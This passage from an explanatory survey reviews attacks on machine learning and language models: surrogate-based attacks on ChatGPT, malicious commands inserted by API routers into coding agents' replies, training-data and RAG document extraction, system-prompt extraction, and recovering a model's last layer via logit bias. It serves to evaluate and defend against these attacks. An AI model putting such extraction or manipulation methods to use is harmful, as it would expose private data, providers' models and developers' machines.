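| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 | $6,480 |

The label-only figures come from 100 images and the others from 1,000. Hiding every score multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200, but nine in ten attacks still succeeded, because an attacker who can keep sending queries can find where the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues also carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned at most ten of its several thousand labels, with scores that did not add up to one.

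These figures date from 2018, and NIST reports that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a provider shouldn't assume that an attacker will need millions. Hiding scores can still be worthwhile if it makes an attack too expensive or too conspicuous. *Input threats*, part of a security guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, recommends obscuring confidence for this reason, but makes an exception for attackers who can use a similar or identical model. The exception matters because Papernot and colleagues trained their 2016 surrogates without seeing any scores.

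### Model Leeching and its 11%

In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues tried the surrogate method on a language model, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. They used SQuAD, a public dataset in which a model answers questions about a passage by copying a few words from it. They sent about 100,000 questions and got 83,335 usable replies in 48 hours for $50. They then trained RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller public model, on most of the replies.

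On questions held back from training, the surrogate gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. As a baseline for this fidelity score, Birch and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on SQuAD's original answers. The models trained on ChatGPT's replies agreed with ChatGPT more often than these baseline models did, by up to 10.49%. Most of the 73% agreement therefore came from the task and the pretrained models, and only a modest part from training on ChatGPT's replies.

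Birch and colleagues then used the surrogate to improve an older attack, AddSent, which adds a false but grammatical sentence to the passage in the hope that the model will draw its answer from it. The original attack succeeded 26% of the time against ChatGPT. They generated more variations, kept the 7,205 that worked best on the surrogate, and sent those to ChatGPT. The success rate rose by 11%. They don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, so the new rate was either about 37% or about 29%.

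The 11% figure comes from a comparison with the original attack, in which nobody had selected the sentences. In the new attack, the attacker generated many candidates and picked the best using a model trained on ChatGPT's replies. The figure doesn't show how much of the difference came from selecting candidates and how much from using that particular model. Selecting them with almost any question-answering model might have helped.

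In Birch and colleagues' chart, examples developed on the surrogate raised the attack's success by 26.08% on the surrogate and by 26.89% on the baseline model trained on SQuAD's original answers. The examples therefore seem to have exploited a weakness that such models share, rather than something the surrogate had learned from ChatGPT. The obvious next step was to select examples on the baseline model and send those to ChatGPT too, but they did not do this.

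The attack is now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that such inserted sentences used to fool language models, but that recent models are much more advanced and resist these simple attacks.

### Comparing attackers with and without the outputs

Attackers can sometimes manipulate a model without first seeing its outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attacks in which the attacker prepares inputs on models he can inspect, without querying the target. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), the attacker trains a text model on the same task as the target but on different data. Both papers call the attacker's model a surrogate, but "stand-in" is clearer here because the model has learned nothing from the target.

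Attacks designed on stand-in models still work against current systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images designed on several public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The images misled closed production models, even after ordinary image degradation, and a screenshot of one was enough to manipulate a reverse image search. Some production models did not recognise the original and the altered picture as the same image when shown both side by side. The attack did not always succeed. According to the paper, it transfers to other models because the alterations contain visible traces of what the attacker wants the model to see, so they may work on any model that interprets images much as CLIP does.

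If a stand-in can do this much, a successful attack through a surrogate doesn't prove that the victim's outputs helped. To find out, a tester needs two attackers with the same method, computing power, number of candidate inputs and query budget. One trains a model on the victim's outputs, while the other trains the same kind of model on answers from another source, such as the original labels of a public dataset. The difference between their attack success rates shows how much the victim's outputs helped.

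Suppose the attack in *Model Leeching* had succeeded 37% of the time with examples selected on the surrogate and 35% with examples selected on the baseline model. ChatGPT's replies would then account for two points of the 11-point gain, and better selection for the other nine. With 7,205 attempts per attacker, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 1.5 points, and two training runs of the same surrogate might differ by more. The tester would have to repeat the training before drawing conclusions from a two-point difference.

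An equal query budget should count the queries used on a surrogate as well as the attack attempts. An attacker who uses 2,000 queries on a surrogate and then makes 100 attempts has used 2,100 queries. An attacker with a stand-in needs no queries beforehand, so he could make 2,100 attempts within the same budget. If the attacker needs only one success, 2,100 mediocre attempts may well beat 100 good ones. A tester should therefore report the stand-in's results at both 100 and 2,100 attempts.

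To test how much a single output field, such as a confidence score, helps an attacker, an evaluator can compare two attackers who both query the victim, only one of whom sees the field. Oksuz and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline for explanations. Ilyas and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but let each of their three attacks run up to a high limit instead of stopping them all at the same number of queries. Their medians suggest that at 50,000 queries, the attacker who saw the top probability would have succeeded on about half of the images, and the attacker who saw only labels on fewer, probably far fewer. A comparison at a fixed number of queries would be more useful to a provider deciding whether to hide its scores than a 90% success rate at 2.7 million queries.

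### Altering an output after the model has produced it

OWASP's (2023) list of machine learning security risks has a separate entry, ML09, for the "output integrity attack". The attacker changes the model's output before it reaches the person or program that uses it, without needing to fool or copy the model.

Many developers have put a third-party API router in that position. These routers give access to many companies' models through one account. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the whole exchange is readable inside the router. The customer's software can't verify that the reply it receives is the one the provider sent.

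The risk is greatest for coding agents, which act on a model's replies by running commands and editing files on a developer's computer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIDEL, a test system built to measure this risk. The paper cites *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), which examined 428 routers and found nine that inserted malicious commands and 18 that misused customers' credentials. But those counts don't show how an agent responds to an altered reply.

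SIDEL first records a model's replies while an agent works on a real software bug in an isolated container. It can then replay those replies unaltered, as a baseline, or with one alteration at a randomly chosen turn. Since everything else in the recording is the same, the researchers can attribute a new action to the alteration rather than to the model's usual variability. SIDEL also records the state of the project's files after each turn.

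Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious actions, which ranged from stealing credentials to introducing a logic bug. They tested four ways of inserting them, from replacing the whole reply to regenerating it so that the explanation matched the action. They ran each configuration 1,200 times, pairing each of three bugs with each of the 400 actions. The main measure was the share of malicious actions that a safeguard blocked before the agent carried them out.

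Four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked none of the malicious actions, whichever way the researchers inserted them. More restrictive settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and the malicious action arrived after the model had finished. Some settings had a model review each action, but the review requests went through the same router.

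The researchers then gave Claude Code two outside safeguards: an allowlist of approved websites and software packages, and a separate reviewing model with a direct connection to its provider. The ranges below cover the four ways of inserting an action.

| Safeguard | Malicious actions blocked | Share of all blocks that hit legitimate actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
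| Reviewer: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Reviewer: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Reviewer: Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Reviewer: Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The last column shows the share of the safeguard's blocks that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate actions that it blocked. In its best result, DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 745 malicious actions and 74 legitimate ones in 1,200 runs, so 9.0% of its blocks were wrong. Every run in the test contained an attack, so this share would be far higher in everyday use, where attacks are rarer. If only one session in 1,000 contained an attack, the same reviewer would make about 62 wrong blocks and 0.6 correct ones per 1,000 sessions, and 99% of its blocks would be wrong.

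A developer who only checked whether the agent fixed the bug would probably miss the attack. In a comparison of four underlying models, the alterations lowered the success rate on the original task by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points. An output integrity test should therefore record what the agent did as well as whether it finished the job. It should also record detection and harm separately, since an action that no safeguard blocks may do no damage.

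The 0% result comes from only three bugs, with one run for each combination of bug and action. The researchers also left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the test doesn't show how many alterations an attentive developer would catch. Software that looks for unusual replies may also help. Crosley reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that such screening flagged 89.0% of plain insertions in the study by Liu and colleagues, but only about half of the evasive ones.

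### What digital signatures fix

Fu and colleagues conclude that the provider has to protect the integrity of its own replies, which a digital signature could do. The provider calculates the signature from the reply with a secret key, and the customer's software checks it with a matching public key. If a router changes even one character, the check fails. Liu and colleagues also propose signed replies, but according to Crosley, they found no major provider that offered them.

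The signature has to cover the commands as well as the visible text. It should also identify the request being answered, or a router could pass off an old signed reply as the answer to a new request. The customer's software must refuse replies without a valid signature. This may be awkward in practice because routers often convert replies from one company's format to another's, and the software could not verify a converted reply unless the router also passed on the original.

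A valid signature proves where a reply came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reply is correct. The provider will sign a wrong answer if an altered image fools the victim, or if an attacker has corrupted the system before the signing step. *Software or Data Integrity Failures* describes a 2023 attack of the second kind on 3CX, a company whose telephone software had 12 million daily users. Attackers got into the servers that built the program and added malicious code, and the altered program then carried 3CX's valid signature.

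A signature also does not stop a router from reading a customer's data or withholding a reply. A genuine reply can still do damage if the receiving program handles it carelessly. A catalogue entry on unchecked model output, reproduced by CVE Find, gives the example of a ChatGPT interface that checked what users typed but not what the model returned, which let malicious code run in a web page. The receiving program therefore has to treat even a signed reply as untrusted input and limit what the reply can do.

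## Recovering training data and private text, 2015 onwards

Some attackers want to recover a model's training records, or private text that an application gives the model while it is running, rather than copy the model or manipulate its answers. The criteria for success differ in each case.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model inversion | A reconstruction of training data, such as a face, or one hidden attribute of a record | The reconstruction is closer to the truth than a guess made without the model |
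| Membership inference | To know whether a record he already has was in the training data | He identifies members while wrongly flagging very few non-members |
| Verbatim extraction | The exact text of a training document | The output matches a training text that the model could not plausibly have guessed |
| Prompt or document leakage | The system prompt, or documents the application looks up | The output contains private text that the model could only have got from the prompt or the documents |

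Oksuz and colleagues treat recovering a hidden attribute as partial inversion. They also note that a score of 0.93 for detecting members of the training set and one of 0.90 for the likeness of a reconstructed image measure different things.

### Faces and hospital records

In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published an influential inversion attack on face recognition systems in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. The attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the labels the system can return. He starts with a plain image, alters the pixels, and keeps the changes that raise the system's confidence in that name. His goal is the resulting picture, whereas Ilyas and colleagues later used a similar search to disguise images.

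Inversion usually produces a blurry image typical of a label, not an exact training photograph. Whether this harms anyone depends on what the label covers. In a face recognition system, each label belongs to one person, so the image resembles that person. The same attack on the "cat" label of an animal classifier would produce roughly an average cat.

As with output manipulation, the tester needs to compare the attacker with one who never sees the model's outputs. If 90% of a hospital's patients have the same diagnosis, an attacker who infers diagnoses with 90% accuracy could have done as well without the model.

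Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against machine learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They attacked models trained through Google's and Amazon's prediction services, and pointed out that a person's presence in a hospital-stay dataset is itself sensitive. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

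To learn what that extra confidence looks like, the attacker trains "shadow models" that imitate the victim. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the steps. The attacker knows which records he used to train each shadow model, so he can label its outputs as coming from members or non-members. He then trains a classifier to tell the two apart and applies it to the victim's output for the target record. A much simpler attack, which flags a record whenever the victim's confidence passes a threshold, was nearly as accurate.

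### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers often scored membership inference attacks by their accuracy on equal numbers of records that were and weren't in the training data, where guessing gets 50%. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that this is the wrong measure, because an attack that reliably exposes a few people is a serious breach even if it reveals nothing about everyone else.

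Suppose that two attacks on a hospital's model each examine 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members flagged | 6,000 (60%) | 100 (1%) |
| Non-members flagged | 4,000 (40%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 99% |
| The same share if only 1 person in 100 is a member | 1.5% | 50% |

Attack A is more accurate, but four in ten of its flags are wrong, and in a more realistic population nearly all of them would be. Attack B's accuracy is close to that of guessing, yet it identifies 100 patients almost with certainty. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of members an attack flags) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members it flags), such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

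They found a real case much like attack A. On a classifier of small photographs, the simple threshold attack was 60% accurate. But of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

The LiRA attack accounts for some examples being easier than others. A model may be very confident about a clear photograph of a horse whether or not it trained on that photograph. The attacker trains some shadow models with the photograph and others without it, records how confident each one is, and compares the target model's confidence with both groups. The attacker flags the photograph as training data only if the evidence is strong enough. At low false positive rates, LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under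 Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes it as widely regarded as the best black-box attack at those rates.

Measuring very low false positive rates requires a large test set. Carlini and colleagues held back 25,000 non-members, so misclassifying just one as a member gave a false positive rate of 0.004%, and the sample was too small to measure a rate of 0.001%.

### Planted secrets and the exposure measure

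The owner of a model can run a more controlled test by planting a secret in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, called such a secret a canary. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news, trained a small language model on it, and calculated the probability the model assigned to that sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

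They turned the ranking into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

Exposure measures how much the model would help someone guess a secret. In a ranked list of a billion possibilities, a secret in first place has an exposure of about 30, and one halfway down has an exposure of 1. Each additional point halves the number of candidates ahead of the secret.

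The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. An exposure of 20 is about the maximum for a six-digit code, but for a nine-digit code it means that about 1,000 candidates are at least as probable as the right one. Testers should therefore report the number of candidates along with the exposure.

Exposure can detect memorisation that ordinary use of the model wouldn't show. The planted number ranked first overall, even though the model's most probable first digit was 0, not 2. Asking the model to complete the sentence would probably have produced a different number, but an attacker who could obtain probabilities for whole candidates would have found the right one.

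The researchers also tested Smart Compose, the Google system that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. They planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. The model showed no measurable memorisation of the rarest canaries. Even after 10,000 insertions the exposure was only 10, meaning that about one alternative in 1,000 ranked as high as the canary. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary it had seen four times.

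Canaries have to go into a training run with the same data and settings as the final model, since these affect the measured exposure. Carlini and colleagues found pairs of models with almost the same accuracy but very different exposure. Memorisation appeared well before the models reached their best performance on new text, so it was not a sign that training had gone on too long.

Researchers still use the method. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes, or canaries, in fine-tuning data, then checks whether the model writes the code and how it ranks the code against alternatives. The ranking can show a slight effect when the writing test shows none. The experiments also include a model fine-tuned without canaries, to check whether planting them affected performance.

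Random-code canaries measure how readily a model memorises random codes, which may differ from how readily it memorises a patient's letter or a page of a novel. Outsiders usually can't plant canaries in a company's training data, so they have to look for real training text in the model's outputs.

### Real text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered training text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated many samples and looked for any to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability. A common phrase is probable under any good language model, so they compared GPT-2's scores with those of a reference, such as another language model. Text that was highly probable only under GPT-2 was more likely to be memorised.

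The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were verbatim training text. In the best combination, 67% of the candidates were. One extracted passage contained a person's full name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. Some passages each appeared in only one training document.

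The figure of about one in three applies to candidates that the researchers had selected because they looked memorised. It does not measure how much of GPT-2's training data an attacker could recover, or how much of the model's ordinary output is copied.

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 unique memorised examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. More than 93% of the strings appeared only once in the outputs, which suggests that much more memorised text remained to be found. The researchers estimated that a larger budget would recover far more.

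Both counts concern models that companies have long since replaced, and each new model has to be tested separately. But the counts showed that large models can memorise individual documents, even though they are trained on most of their text only a few times.

### One sample or a thousand

Many tests of memorisation give the model the first 50 tokens of a known training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. The model usually runs in greedy mode, always picking the most probable next token, so it gives the same continuation every time. But customers often use a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and they can ask more than once.

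Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, published at a conference in 2025, calculate the probability q that one random sample reproduces the text exactly. The probability that at least one of n independent samples does so is then:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q = 0.001, a single sample will almost certainly not contain the text. The chance that none of 1,000 samples contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who draws that many has about a 63% chance of getting it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples. By the same reasoning, a tester who sees no leak in 1,000 samples can conclude only that q is probably below about 0.3%.

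A test that uses only greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can miss text that is easy to extract. In one example from Pythia 12B, an open model, greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of an email's continuation but got the next one wrong, because the correct token was only the second most probable. A random sample had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

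Greedy decoding can also reproduce a passage that random sampling rarely produces. If a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.87, greedy decoding picks all of them every time, but a random sample contains all 50 only about once in 1,000 attempts, since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001.

Hayes and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, which were in Pythia's training data.

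| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Maximum with random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The maximum assumes that an attacker can take unlimited samples. An attacker with a limited number of queries may do worse than the greedy figure suggests. The choice of method can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than a similar model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, under greedy decoding, but less under random sampling.

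An attacker who sees only finished text has to take thousands of samples to estimate q, the probability that the model generates a given passage. A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate q by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses this method on books and counts a passage as extracted if q is above a chosen threshold.

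### When the model could have guessed

A language model can also produce a training text without having memorised it. It may complete "Thank you for your" with the same four words that a particular email used because people often write them. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by running the same test on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that the model had not seen. With 500,000 samples per email and a required success probability of 90%, the model would reproduce 0.3% of the unseen emails, against 4.4% of the Enron emails. The higher Enron rate suggests memorisation, but spam and office correspondence differ in how predictable they are, which might explain part of the gap.

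Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, call for controls that match the training texts more closely in source, format and length. The tester must also use the same prompts and scoring on both. A training text counts as memorised only if its score beats a threshold set by the controls. If the tester uses 999 controls and requires a higher score than all of them, a new text from outside the training data has at most a one in 1,000 chance of passing, provided it is comparable to the controls. That limit applies to each text separately, so someone who tests 10,000 such texts should still expect up to ten false alarms.

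They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The training texts were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated between 2021 and 2023, and the controls were 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the model's training data ended. These are the greedy results:

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False positive rate from controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
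| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model would produce about a quarter of the apparent leakage at ten tokens by prediction alone, but almost none of it at 50 tokens. The 0.04% comes from a single control passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

Such contamination is common because new writing quotes old writing. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, pairing each book in the training data with a later one by the same author. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The training data probably contained the poem many times, so the researchers removed such quoted passages before setting the threshold.

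One study searched for short prompts that made a model produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and treated success as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues later repeated the search with Llama 2 13B and found a prompt that worked, but they also found one that produced a remark a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but finding a prompt that produces it is not evidence that it did.

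Judged against the control book, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 queries. Some passages that passed the threshold were so improbable that an attacker sending 1,000 queries a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract them. These passages are relevant to what the model contains, which may be the question in a copyright case, but not to what a customer could extract.

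A model may still have memorised text that fails the test, since a different prompt might make the model produce it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise concludes that there is no single answer to how much models memorise, partly because the tools for measuring it are imprecise.

### The dispute over membership in language models

Researchers disagree about whether membership inference works on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues reported that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to huge training datasets, most of which the models process only about once, and to phrasing repeated so often that texts in the training data (members) are hard to distinguish from texts outside it (non-members). They also found that some attacks appeared to succeed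 because the members and non-members came from different periods. If the members are older, an attack may only be telling old text from new.

A 2025 study led by Hayes, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up LiRA and got better results. The attack could beat guessing on language models, but it remained weak in practical settings. It also takes a lot of compute, because the tester has to train many language models to attack one.

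Membership attacks can give weak results on average even when long passages can be extracted from the model. GPT-2's average error on its training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, which gives an attack little evidence about a typical document. But the model had memorised a small number of documents well enough to reproduce parts of them. An attack may therefore fail on nearly every document and still give strong evidence about a few.

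Some researchers go further and doubt that extracting a text from a model proves the text was in its training data. According to Cooper and colleagues, two papers from 2025 argued that models can complete, word for word, real text that they were not trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen text often had near-copies in the training data, and that a comparison with matched controls would show whether the model was merely predicting the text rather than recalling it.

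Matching is difficult, however, and their own Wikipedia test is open to the objection about dates. An entry from 2024 may describe events that are missing from the model's training data, which would make it harder to predict than an older entry even if the model had memorised neither. The controls would then understate the false positive rate. This matters more for ten-token continuations than for 50-token ones, since general information about a subject is rarely enough to predict 50 exact tokens. At present, a long and unusual verbatim match is good evidence that a text was in the training data, but a membership score for an ordinary document is not.

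### Leaks from stored documents

Many applications give a language model documents that were not in its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a document store for passages related to the user's question and passes them to the model with the question. To extract private documents from such a system, an attacker has to get the search to return them and the model to disclose them.

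Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, score these two steps separately. They tested six attacks and four defences on stores of medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon facts. They also ran three of the attacks on medical data in Chinese and Vietnamese. The Vietnamese results show why the separate scores are useful:

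| Attack | Retrieval score | Word overlap with retrieved text | Word overlap when told to summarise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 7.5% | 100% | 4.2% |
| DGEA, which seeks unexplored parts of the store | 39.5% | 99.0% | 12.9% |
| IKEA, which asks ordinary-looking questions | 24.2% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The random queries kept retrieving the same few documents, but the model copied them out in full. IKEA's queries retrieved a wider range of documents, which the model paraphrased. A paraphrase can disclose a diagnosis as well as a quotation can, even if it shares few words with the source, so Qi and colleagues also measure similarity of meaning.

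Their retrieval score divides the number of distinct target documents by the total number of documents returned, including repeats, so it can easily be mistaken for the share of the store that was extracted. If 200 queries return ten documents each and 600 of the 2,000 are distinct, the score is 30%, but the attacker has reached only about 0.5% of a store of 112,000 medical conversations.

A defence can raise an attack's score. When the researchers made the search reject poor matches, DGEA's average score fell from 60.9% to 24.0%, but IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. The filter had probably removed many repeated documents from IKEA's total, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that more documents leaked. A tester should also report how many distinct documents the attacker obtained and what share of the store they make up.

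Qi and colleagues modified all six attacks in the benchmark so that each new query had to differ from the previous ones, and every attack's retrieval score improved. IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 35.5% when no defences were in place. IKEA also got past a filter for malicious requests that stopped most of the other attacks, because its questions looked innocent.

A RAG test has to rule out answers that the model invented. Qi and colleagues count a query as successful only if the search returned at least one target document and another language model judges the answer informative. This excludes answers for which the search found nothing relevant, but a query would still count if the model received a real document and made something up anyway. Their combined measure is stricter because it counts a document only if the answer is sufficiently similar to it.

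The model may also have memorized the document during training. Harry Potter is an obvious example, and the Enron emails were in the training data of Pythia and other models. The tester can check by removing the documents from the store and sending the same queries again. If the model still produces the text, the store was not necessary for the leak. Planting invented records with random codes in the store is a better test, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

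### System prompts and invented instructions

Random codes also help check whether an extracted system prompt is real. Vassilev and colleagues' figure of more than 60% of prompts extracted in some settings depends on comparing the output with the real prompts, which an outside attacker doesn't have. A model asked about its instructions may invent a convincing set. Asking again isn't a reliable check, because the model may invent much the same instructions each time.

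A tester who controls the application can put a random code in the system prompt, run the attack, and then repeat it with a different code and with no code. If each code appears in the output only when it is in the prompt, the model is disclosing the prompt. A code of 12 random letters and digits is too long to guess by luck. The tester must keep the code out of the user's messages, or the model might only be repeating it from there. The tester should also search any visible reasoning trace, since private data may appear there and not in the final answer.

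A code detects only verbatim disclosure, but a paraphrase of the instructions may be enough for a competitor. To detect paraphrases, the tester can list the instructions and check which ones the attacker recovered. Some of these may be guesses, since many prompts tell the model to be polite or to refuse dangerous requests. The tester should therefore run the same attack on the application with an unrelated prompt and exclude any instruction that the attacker also "recovers" there.

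## Recovering model weights from token probabilities, 2024

In March 2024 two groups of researchers, working separately, showed that an attacker could use token probabilities to recover some of a model's parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models for under $20, apart from a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. They needed only two ordinary features of OpenAI's API, one that returned token probabilities and one that let customers adjust them.

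### Why the last layer shows in the outputs

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Its last layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights, W, to get the logits:

z = Wh

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h. The length of h, called the hidden width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, so it calculates each set of 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

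Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a hidden width of two. The table shows its logits for four prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, −1) | Prompt 4, h = (4, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −4 | 2 |

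The attacker sees only the logits, which form a five-by-four matrix. The third column is the second minus the first, and the fourth is the sum of the first two. Any further response would also be a combination of the first two, because the model makes every response by mixing the two columns of W. The matrix therefore has rank two, where the rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built. The rank cannot exceed the hidden width, and it almost always equals the width once the attacker has more responses than that.

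A standard calculation called singular value decomposition can detect these sums in a matrix with thousands of columns and rounding errors, where nobody could spot them by eye. It finds the direction in which the responses extend furthest, then does the same among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction's singular value measures how far the responses extend along it. The toy matrix has singular values of 13.2, 7.2, 0 and 0, so its rank is two. If every logit were off by up to 0.01, the last two values would be slightly above zero but below 0.05. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the biggest proportional drop from one singular value to the next.

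The same calculation gives the attacker a matrix that does the job of W, but not W itself. In the toy case he could simply use the first two responses as his two columns, which makes token A's row (1, 3) instead of (1, 0). With hidden vectors of (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), his matrix reproduces all 20 logits in the table. In general, for any invertible matrix G (one whose effect can be undone):

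Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can recover W exactly from the outputs of a standard transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. If W were replaced by WG, the earlier layers could produce G⁻¹h instead of h, and the outputs would be the same. In principle, an attacker could narrow G down to something like a rotation, but the researchers had no efficient way to do it.

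### From five probabilities to every logit

No commercial service the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most probable tokens. The log probability of token i is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in that response:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Customers could see log probabilities for only the top five tokens in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, but another feature, logit bias, let them add a number to the logits of tokens they chose, for example to ban a word. An attacker could use it to lift an unlikely token into the top five, where its log probability became visible, then subtract the added amount and compare that token with one left unbiased. By repeating this across the vocabulary, the attacker could reconstruct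 all the logits for a prompt, relative to one another.

Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks for more restricted services. These are the best results for each kind of access:

| What the attacker can use | Queries per logit | Precision of the recovered logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top five log probabilities and logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Top log probability and logit bias | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
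| Logit bias only | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

In the last row, the attacker changes the bias and sees only which token the model picks, not the probabilities. The attack still worked without the probabilities, but it needed about 15 times as many queries.

### Checking the recovered weights

The researchers first tested the method on six open models, whose weights they could look up. It found the exact width of three models and was one short for two more. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. At its default precision, that model used only 757 directions. The other 11 appeared, with very small singular values, only when the researchers ran the model at higher precision. The method therefore measures the width that a model effectively uses, which may be slightly less than the width its designers chose.

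To check the recovered weights, the researchers used the real matrix to find the G that gave the best match, then measured the remaining error. An attacker, who lacks the real matrix, couldn't do this. The typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. Choosing the best G cannot explain such a close match, because for LLaMA 7B, a random matrix fitted in the same way would leave an error nearly as large as the weights themselves.

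They then attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
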